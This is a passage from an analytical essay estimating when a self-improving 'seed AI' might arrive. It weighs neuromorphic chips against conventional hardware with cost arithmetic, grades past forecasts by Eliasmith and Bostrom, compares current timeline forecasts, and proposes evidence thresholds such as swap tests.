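To make AI researchers cheaper, neuromorphic chips must run a leading model for many users at a lower total cost than conventional chips. Nobody has shown that they can. The best measured saving for a language model is about half, and it covers only energy use in a very small model. Commercial plans also involve small models. Patel and Singh report that BrainChip, which makes neuromorphic chips for wearables and similar devices, hopes to run models with about 1.2 billion parameters.

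NorthPole's speed is a better argument, but conventional chips also compete on speed. When a chip serves one user, the most tokens it can generate per second is roughly its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model's weights. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so Nvidia's B200, which reads 8 terabytes per second, can generate at most 57 tokens per second. Storing each weight in 4 bits raises the limit to 229 on the same chip. Groq's chips keep the weights in on-chip memory, which they can read about ten times as fast as the B200 reads its memory.

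For training, neuromorphic chips would have to beat GPUs at the work that suits GPUs best, and they haven't yet trained a large language model.

Learning during use is a more interesting possibility, because an AI that learned from every attempt might become a better improver without waiting for its next round of training. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith (2015) describes how Qualcomm used a simulation of a planned chip called Zeroth to teach a robot to visit only white boxes. To move the date, the same kind of learning would have to make a large model better at research without damaging what it already knows. GPUs can also update a model's weights while it is in use, so we seem to lack a learning method more than a chip. Manufacturing differences also make each analogue chip behave slightly differently, so what one chip learns may not copy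 cleanly to another.

Someone has to discover the brain's algorithms before any chip can run them. For neuromorphic chips to move the date this way, the algorithms would also have to run much better on them than on GPUs, and nobody can test that until the algorithms exist.

### The years saved

Suppose neuromorphic chips multiply the computation a developer can afford by *g*, once. Without them, the computation available grows by a factor of *f* each year. The gain is worth as many years as conventional growth would take to deliver the same increase:

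years saved = ln(g) / ln(f)

| Yearly growth without the chips | Twofold gain | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.3 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| 5 times | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

The top row matches the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms. The bottom row shows what remains if spending stops growing, algorithms stop improving and only conventional chips get cheaper. Neuromorphic chips would therefore matter most if AI progress had slowed badly for other reasons.

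If growth is fivefold a year, a tenfold gain from neuromorphic chips would bring a seed AI into the late 2030s only if it would otherwise arrive between January 2040 and mid-2041. A seed AI due in 2032 would arrive sooner with the chips but would exist by the late 2030s without them, and the gain would be too small to bring one forward from 2060 to the 2030s.

The table's figures also hold only if the gain applies to all of a developer's computation. Suppose half the budget goes to running agents and the chips make that half ten times cheaper, but training and experiments stay on GPUs. The total cost falls to 55% of what it was, so *g* is only 1.8. At fivefold annual growth, that saves about four and a half months.

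Neuromorphic chips could do more if they improved faster than conventional ones year after year. Raising the growth rate from 2.5 to 3 times a year would give roughly an extra tenfold gain over thirteen years.

### Energy and cost

Most claims about neuromorphic chips concern energy, which is only part of the cost of computation. If energy makes up a tenth of the total cost, using a tenth as much energy cuts the total by 9%. At fivefold annual growth, that would bring the date forward by about three weeks. Even free electricity would save just 10%. A chip that used a tenth of the energy but raised the other costs by 10% would save nothing.

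A tenth is a reasonable guess for energy's share of the cost of computing. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency data cited by Patel and Singh. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, that comes to about $39 billion. The five largest technology companies alone spent more than $400 billion on data centres in the same year. The comparison is rough, since buildings and chips last for several years and most of the electricity didn't go to AI. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had the impression that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together made up less than half the cost of computing. Even if energy alone were half, a tenfold energy saving would bring the date forward by only four and a half months.

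Energy efficiency matters more when a developer can't get more electricity at any reasonable price. A data centre with a fixed 100-megawatt connection can do ten times as much computation if each operation takes a tenth of the energy, however cheap the electricity is. Rager and Webster argue that neuromorphic hardware may play a significant role in running AI because GPUs face limits on energy efficiency, speed and transistor size. They are most likely to be right where developers can't get more power.

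The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI-focused ones tripling their use over five years. Tripling in five years means growing about 25% a year, far slower than AI spending has grown recently. Suppose electricity becomes the limit, its supply to AI grows by 25% a year, and conventional chips do 40% more work per joule each year. Physical computation then grows by a factor of 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75 a year, and a tenfold energy saving equals about four years of that growth. But if algorithms also keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, effective computation grows 5.25-fold a year, and the same saving equals only 1.4 years of growth.

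Electricity may not be the tightest limit. The IEA also reported a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. NorthPole doesn't use this memory and is made with an older manufacturing process, so chips like it might add to the supply of computation without competing for the scarcest parts. They would need a lot of silicon, because NorthPole took 84 cards to run a fairly small model.

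### How much computation a brain does

The hope of copying the brain rests partly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. A common figure, from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is about 10^15 operations per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs roughly 10^24 operations while growing up. Cotra used this total in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive and called it the "lifetime anchor". That much computation cost about $10 million in 2019.

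By Patel and Singh's figures, training GPT-3 took about a third as much computation as a human brain performs during childhood, Llama 3 70B took about six times as much, and GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much. The resulting models are very capable, but they don't learn the way people do. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas someone who heard one word every second, day and night, for thirty years would hear about a billion words.

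Cotra multiplied the lifetime anchor's total by about 1,000 to allow for computers being less efficient than brains, and gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some rich company could already have trained such an AI, and none had. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes replies that no company could have done it because nobody knows the brain's algorithm. If he is right, cheaper chips don't remove that obstacle, and if Cotra is right, they bring the date forward only by the number of years in the table above.

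Byrnes also estimates that simulating a brain on chips that perform 5 billion operations per joule would take about 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the power a real brain uses. He later added that the chips might be much less efficient. At 200 kilowatts, the electricity would cost only about $20 an hour. A chip ten times as efficient would save $18 an hour, which is little compared with what a good AI researcher earns.

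He expects the real requirement to be far lower, because engineers who understand an algorithm don't have to simulate the cells that run it. A small circuit of about 30 neurons, for example, can send a wave of activity round in a loop. A program that simulated the circuit would have to track every neuron and connection, but a programmer who knew what it did could replace it with one line of code:

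y = sin(ωt + φ)

Chips built to imitate neurons are most useful to someone who has to copy the brain without understanding it, since anyone who does understand it may do just as well with a GPU.

Byrnes also considers whether communication between ordinary chips would slow down a simulated brain. He imagines 400 chips that each simulate a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide. Most connections are shorter than that and would stay on one chip. By his estimate, the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than a simple count of the brain's signals implies. The estimate may be badly wrong, since two ways of estimating one input gave answers that differed 17-fold, but only a very large error would rule out ordinary chips.

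### Cannell's memristor brain

In the early 2010s, long before he argued against a rapid takeoff, Cannell proposed a much more ambitious use of brain-like hardware. He started from the brain's memory, which can compare a sentence with everything the brain knows in a few dozen steps because each synapse both stores information and computes with it. A conventional processor has to fetch its data first, and may use hundreds of thousands of transistors for one multiplication, which is roughly the job of a single synapse. The processor's answer is far more precise, but AI mostly works with noisy data and doesn't need that precision.

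Cannell thought memristors could do the job of synapses. A human-sized brain would need about 10^14 of them. He expected memristors to compete with flash memory on price, so he estimated the memory would cost about $200,000. Electronic circuits switch about a million times as fast as neurons, so the artificial brain could do a year of thinking every 30 seconds. He thought running one at that speed would be worth it even if it took a megawatt and several million dollars.

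If this worked, neuromorphic hardware would bring the date forward by far more than a year or two. A thousand such brains would do a thousand years of thinking in 30 seconds, which no conventional chip could match. Cannell also assumed a complete understanding of the brain's circuits, which he thought wasn't far off for the cortex, so he wasn't claiming that memristors alone would be enough.

That assumption is the main weakness, because whoever builds the machine has to know how to connect 10^14 memristors, and researchers still don't have an agreed theory of the cortex. One reader objected that a synapse isn't much like a memristor, since synapses grow and where they connect is part of how the brain learns. Another pointed out that the estimate leaves out several hard problems in going from one fast artificial neuron to a working cortex.

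The power estimate is also optimistic. A brain uses about 20 watts, so running one a million times faster at the same energy per operation would take 20 megawatts. Cannell's estimate of one megawatt would require hardware 20 times as efficient as the brain. Traffic between brain regions, which he put at about 100 gigabits per second, would have to rise to 100 petabits per second. He hoped optical connections would eventually carry it.

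Cannell noted that a mind this fast would find every ordinary computer a million times slower, so compiling a simple program might seem to take a year. If it did AI research, a week-long training run would feel like 19,000 years. It could plan its experiments with great care, but it would spend nearly all its time waiting for results unless the experiments also ran on much faster hardware.

Cannell also relied on HP's prediction that it would have affordable memristors on the market in 2013. In August 2026, Patel and Singh still described memristive synapses as early-stage compared with digital chips.

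### Grading Eliasmith's forecast

Eliasmith's predictions were specific enough to check. He expected existing projects to run millions and then billions of neurons in real time within three to four years, or by about 2019. He assumed that measures such as the number of neurons per chip would double about every 18 months, or grow tenfold every five years. He expected machines with human-level abilities in about fifty years, and thought most would run on neuromorphic hardware because conventional chips would need too much power.

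| Prediction | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Billions of neurons by about 2019 | Hala Point reached 1.15 billion in 2024, and Darwin Monkey has over 2 billion |
| Neurons per chip grow tenfold every five years | About 1 million in 2014 and about 1 million in 2024 |
| Human-level machines by about 2065 | Too early to judge |

If Hala Point is a fair test, Eliasmith's first prediction was about five years too early. His prediction for the growth of individual chips was further off. At his rate, the number of neurons per chip should have grown about 100-fold in the ten years after IBM's TrueNorth, which held a million in 2014. Each of Hala Point's 1,152 chips holds about as many as TrueNorth did, although Intel's neurons are more flexible, and Darwin Monkey's chips hold about 2 million each. The large machines are large mainly because they contain many chips, so they provide little evidence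 that the technology is improving faster than conventional computing.

If whole systems doubled in size every 18 months from Hala Point's launch, they would have as many neurons as the brain in 2033 and as many synapses in 2038. A rich buyer could get there sooner by combining many Hala Points. Enough of them to match the brain's synapses would draw about 2 megawatts, which is little for a modern data centre. Nobody has built such a machine, presumably because nobody would know what to run on it.

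Eliasmith believed that theory was ahead of hardware, and that slow computers were the main limit on brain models like his own, Spaun, which could do eight tasks. Spaun had 6.5 million neurons, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019). Hala Point has room for nearly 180 times as many, so if Eliasmith had been right about the bottleneck, much more capable brain models should now be possible. The biggest advances since 2015 have instead come from training ordinary networks with backpropagation at enormous scale, which he doubted would be enough.

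Near the end of *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, Eliasmith himself calls the need to solve "difficult algorithmic and integration problems" the most fragile part of his prediction. The philosopher Daniela Hill similarly argues in *Future Games*, a reply to Eliasmith, that even if brain-like hardware and advanced technology were necessary for an artificial mind, they wouldn't be sufficient. Spending billions on research wouldn't guarantee one either, because the money might produce no real progress.

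### The time it takes to adopt a new chip

A better chip doesn't help until factories make it in large numbers and programmers can use it. IBM introduced TrueNorth in 2014, and twelve years later its successor, NorthPole, was still moving towards production. Nvidia and its main rivals now release a new generation of chips roughly every year.

A neuromorphic chip could lose most of its advantage before anyone can buy it. Suppose a laboratory builds one that does ten times as much work per dollar as the best GPU of 2026, but takes five years to bring it to market. If conventional chips improve by a factor of 1.5 each year, they will do 7.6 times as much work per dollar by then, leaving the new chip only a 1.3-fold advantage. If computing power is growing fivefold a year, that advantage brings the date forward by about two months.

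Even a rich company can fail to develop a competitive AI chip. Tesla designed its own training system, Dojo, with plenty of fast memory on each chip, but wound the project down in 2025. Elon Musk called the second generation "an evolutionary dead end", although reports in early 2026 suggested a partial revival. GPUs still account for about 80% of AI chip revenue. Most AI software is written for GPUs or similar chips, which gives developers another reason to wait to switch until a new chip is much better.

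An AI that could move a whole training system to an unfamiliar chip might shorten the delay. But it would already be doing much of the work expected of a borderline seed AI, and it would still have to wait for factories to make the chips.

A brain-like algorithm would also take time to put to use. In his essay on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes looks at what happened after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. The software library TensorFlow followed in 2015, and PyTorch and Google's first TPU chip in 2016. GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion parameters, came in 2019, seven years after AlexNet. Byrnes guesses that a new algorithm would need three to six years, because it could reuse much of the existing equipment, money and expertise. For the algorithm to be ready by the end of 2039, someone would have to discover it by the end of 2036 if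 it needed three years, or by the end of 2033 if it needed six.

If an AI needed special chips, that could also slow its self-improvement once it had begun. Kokotajlo describes a "hardware underhang", in which researchers know how to build an advanced AI before they have enough suitable hardware. If the AI runs only on expensive chips built for its design, its developers can't quickly make thousands of copies, and any improvement that changes the design may have to wait for a new chip. A seed AI on ordinary GPUs could test the same change as soon as it had written the code.

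## What evidence would support a date in the late 2030s

A forecast that a seed AI will come from new algorithms, brain-like chips and existing tools could mean that the AI needs all three, or that any one would be enough. The first claim is much less likely to come true than the second, and people who predict a date often don't say which they mean.

### All three or any one

Suppose, for illustration, that by the end of 2039 new hardware has a 50% chance of success, new algorithms 50% and a combination of existing tools 30%. If the three are independent and a borderline seed AI needs all of them, its chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5%. If any one is enough, its chance is 1 minus the chance that all three fail, or 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 82.5%.

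In reality the three aren't independent. A collapse in AI investment would make all of them less likely, while an AI that writes good code could help engineers design chips and test algorithms. To see how much this matters, suppose good and bad conditions for AI research are equally likely. In good conditions the three chances are 80%, 80% and 50%, and in bad conditions they are 20%, 20% and 10%, so the averages are the same as before.

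| What a borderline seed AI needs | If the three are independent | If they share good or bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7.5% | 16% |
| Existing tools, plus new hardware or new algorithms | 22.5% | 26% |
| Any one | 82.5% | 70% |

The values in the top and bottom rows move closer together but stay far apart. No matter how the three parts are linked, the chance of all three can't exceed 30%, which is the chance of the least likely one, and the chance of at least one can't fall below 50%. So a forecaster should state what a seed AI needs before considering how the parts are linked.

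The two calculations also need different probabilities for hardware. If a seed AI needs all three advances, the 50% is the chance that good neuromorphic chips will exist. If any one is enough, the probability must be the chance that the chips would produce a seed AI without a new algorithm or better tools. That chance is probably close to zero, because a chip that runs today's models more cheaply doesn't make them better at research. Setting it to zero lowers the 82.5% to 65%.

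A detailed scenario comes true only if every step in it happens. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but that a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think through.

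Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computation, a new kind of AI, large groups of AI agents, and recursive improvement. Developers can pursue all four at once, so a dead end on one needn't stop progress. A forecast therefore looks safer if it needs only one of these routes to work. But all four use a lot of computation, so a shortage of chips could slow them all.

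Evidence of fast progress supports the claim that a seed AI will exist *by* the late 2030s, since one that arrived in 2028 would count. Someone who predicts that it will arrive *in* the late 2030s must also explain why it won't come sooner.

### What current forecasters are predicting

None of the best-known forecasts is about a borderline seed AI, so any date has to come from forecasts of something else. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts when AI could replace software engineers. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts when a model will train its own successor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of when AI will outperform most professionals, made by experts and by "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The research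 group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI to write code | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Clark | A leading model trains its successor without human help | 30% for 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
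| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, first wording | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, second wording | Every occupation becomes fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

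The AI Futures Project calls its milestone an automated coder. Its simplest method assumes that the extra speed AI gives to coding grows exponentially:

speed-up = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here *u* is the speed-up today, *t* is the number of months from now, and *d* is the number of months the extra speed takes to double. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, uses a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

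Today's speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up factor of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4. The table applies the formula to this range of starting points, using both the project's doubling time and a much longer one.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Extra speed doubles every five months | Extra speed doubles every year |
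|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | spring 2030 | mid-2035 |
| 1.2 | spring 2029 | early 2033 |
| 2 | spring 2028 | late 2030 |
| 4 | autumn 2027 | spring 2029 |

Even the slowest combination produces an automated coder before 2036. Under this model, the date moves to the late 2030s only if growth slows by more than half. A bad estimate of the starting point would not be enough on its own.

The project also extended trends in AI companies' revenue and in METR's time horizons, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo takes some encouragement from this, but the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who accepts Halstead's 80% by 2035 but sees a one-in-four chance that politics causes a long delay should arrive at 60%.

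An automated coder would be a strong sign that a borderline seed AI was close, because it could build and run self-improvement loops with little human help. It wouldn't be proof, since people might have made all the improvements that produced it. A borderline seed AI could also arrive before an automated coder, because it doesn't have to replace human programmers.

Clark's milestone is stricter about human help, which a borderline system may still need. It is looser in another way, because a model could train a successor by following its developers' recipe without being better at improving AI than the model before it. Like Anthropic, Clark argues that most AI research needs few radical ideas. If no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, he thinks that will show a fundamental flaw in the current approach, and people will have to invent something new. If that invention had a 40%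 chance of arriving in the next eleven years, the total chance by the end of 2039 would be 60% + 40% × 40% = 76%.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher standard. Its AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Most of the panel must also agree that it does. Multiplying the experts' median answers to two questions gives about a 20% chance by 2039, although multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the right probability. An AI that met this standard could almost certainly do AI research, but a borderline seed AI wouldn't need to know any law or accounting. The 20% is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess for a borderline seed AI.

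Their forecast also has a wide spread around its median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Genewein and colleagues warn that a median may not be much use for decisions when growth could be exponential or faster, because small differences in the growth rate lead to enormous differences later.

In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers' forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some were asked when machines could do every task, and others were asked about the full automation of labour. Their median dates were 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The median date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Neither question was specifically about AI research, and the researchers answered in 2023, before language models could do much of it.

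The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about when the first "general AI system" will arrive, and one of the tests is assembling a model car from instructions. A seed AI could fail that test, so slow progress in robotics could delay the Metaculus date without delaying a seed AI. METR (2025) addressed seed AI more directly in a pilot survey about how much AI might accelerate its own development, but only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part.

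Whether a milestone has been reached can depend on how a single word is defined. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI's research intern met a strict definition that required it to be "autonomous", even though OpenAI had already announced that the intern existed. Clark later wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", but by "singularity" he meant a time when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them, which wouldn't require an AI to improve itself.

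### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for superhuman AI in the first third of this century, or by about 2033 (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom 1998). He estimated that a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 1.5 × 10^12. Assuming that computers would double in speed every 12 to 18 months, he expected them to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. They reached the lower figure in 2005 and the higher one by 2018.

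Bostrom thought an AI modelled on the brain would need three more things: the brain's learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input. He believed scientists were close to finding the learning rules and might understand the cortex well enough by 2004 to 2008 to simulate it efficiently. Scientists still have no agreed theory of the cortex. He also thought backpropagation didn't scale well to large networks, yet developers now use it to train the largest models. Even if superhuman AI arrives by 2033, as Bostrom expected, he will have been wrong about how to build it. Eliasmith was wrong about hardware, expecting neuromorphic chips to improve much faster than they did.

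Expert forecasts can also change more than the dates in surveys suggest, because the surveys ask about different milestones. More than a decade ago, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found a median estimate of even odds for high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. They defined this as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The Forecasting Research Institute's median is 2050, but for the much harder milestone of outperforming the 90th percentile in every office job.

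Short-term forecasts are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from late 2025. The table combines results from both with those of the 2026 survey. Where it gives two figures, the first is from superforecasters and the second from experts.

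| What they predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | AI reached gold level in July 2025 |
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (both from experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.5 and 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May |
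| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | $4.50 and $3.50 per kilogram | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. Neuromorphic chips are more like green technology, because they need factories, suppliers and buyers. Five results are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to assume that hardware will also arrive sooner than experts expect.

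The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. One of these problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-generated proof about a version of these equations among the achievements of 2026. If mathematicians accept the proof and it meets the prize's conditions, even the most optimistic of these experts may have been too cautious.

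Other forecasters have been too optimistic about AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined survey forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The project also keeps revising its dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, a few months after the project had moved its dates later.

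These results don't show how to correct a forecast for 2039, because AI can do well on a benchmark long before it can do research. Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, since it hasn't happened. In the 2022 tournament, people who did better on short-term questions didn't share any particular view of long-term risks. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that assumed every trend would continue.

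That rule doesn't help much with a seed AI, because nobody has measured its defining feature often enough to produce a trend. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found four matched swap tests, each of a different system. A forecaster can extend the trend in coding speed or computation, but then has to guess what level of either would produce an improver gain on real AI research.

### What would count as a sign

An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

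new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the claim is true ÷ chance of the sign if it is false)

Suppose someone gives a borderline seed AI a 40% chance of existing by the end of 2039, or odds of 2 to 3. If they then see evidence that is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 8 to 3, or 73%. If the evidence is only 1.1 times as likely, the chance rises to just 42%.

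The thresholds below are judgement calls, chosen to make each sign hard to produce by accident.

| Sign | Threshold | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swap test on ordinary AI research | The later improver wins clearly over at least ten paired runs, on unseen tasks and at equal total cost | A borderline seed AI exists for those tasks | The tasks are too narrow, or the final grader shares the loop's biases |
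| Repeated swap tests with growing gains | Four new improvers in a row, each with a larger improver gain than the last | Gains compound over that stretch | They might fade in the next round |
| Sustained acceleration | The pace doubles twice within five years after allowing for extra computation, and outsiders check the raw data | AI is speeding up research by a large and growing amount | AI may simply be taking over more of the work, which has to end once it does all of it |
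| Results without human rescue | 20 complete rounds in a row, announced in advance, with full logs | The loop can run without people | People may have done the hardest part when they set up the tests |
| A leading model trained on neuromorphic chips | It matches the best GPU-trained model of its year at a lower total cost | The chips could help with training, not just running models | It may have learned from the answers of a model trained on GPUs |

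A swap test also needs a comparison with plain repetition. An improver may look good only because it makes many attempts and keeps the best, which the original system could have done with the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend testing both on equal budgets. They also warn against drawing conclusions about open-ended work from tasks that a computer can easily check.

If all 20 rounds of the test without human rescue succeed, and each has the same chance of success, we can be 95% confident only that this chance is at least 86%. Showing with the same confidence that it is at least 99% would take about 300 successes in a row. Clark similarly points out that a safety method that works 99.9% of the time in each generation has only about a 61% chance of still working after 500 generations.

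Acceleration may be the hardest sign to interpret. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the US think tank IFP, found good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research but much less understanding of how much this would speed up AI progress. METR's review of Anthropic came closest to meeting the threshold, but it covered one company and found only one doubling.

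A neuromorphic training run would matter a great deal to someone who thinks a seed AI needs brain-like chips, but to someone who expects GPUs to be enough, it would mainly mean cheaper computation.

### Signs that should lower confidence

The clearest evidence against a date in the late 2030s would be several large, careful swap tests that found no improver gain on AI research even as the models got better. Tests as small as the one on AIDE² would be weak evidence. If gains appeared but faded at every attempt, that would count against compounding but not against a borderline seed AI.

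Missing Clark's deadline at the end of 2028 would be strong evidence against a fully automated loop built from today's methods, but weaker evidence against a borderline system, in which people could still supply the ideas.

Slow progress could make a date in the late 2030s more likely and an earlier one less likely. If AI speeds up coding twofold in August 2026 but only fivefold by the end of 2030, the extra speed will have grown from 100% to 400%, doubling twice in 52 months. At that rate, an automated coder would arrive in late 2035. A further slowdown would delay it to the late 2030s, and if progress stopped completely, it would not arrive at all.

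The companies' own reports could also lower confidence. FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. This is weak evidence in 2026, but it would be much stronger if every leading company still reported the same in 2034 and outside evaluators agreed.

A long fall in AI investment or a strictly enforced international ban would make every route less likely. The failure of neuromorphic chips would weaken only the forecasts that depend on them. If such chips still couldn't train a large model by the mid-2030s, manufacturers would have little time to mass-produce them before 2040.

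### What isn't evidence

Neuron counts show how large a machine is but not what it can learn. A high benchmark score at the end of a run doesn't show an improver gain, and neither does the number of changes a system has accepted or its ability to edit its own improver. A few successful rounds don't show that the gains are growing.

Companies' targets mostly show what the companies are trying to do. Several forecasts with similar dates provide less support if they all extend METR's time horizons or rely on the same survey of Anthropic's staff, because one error could make all of them wrong.
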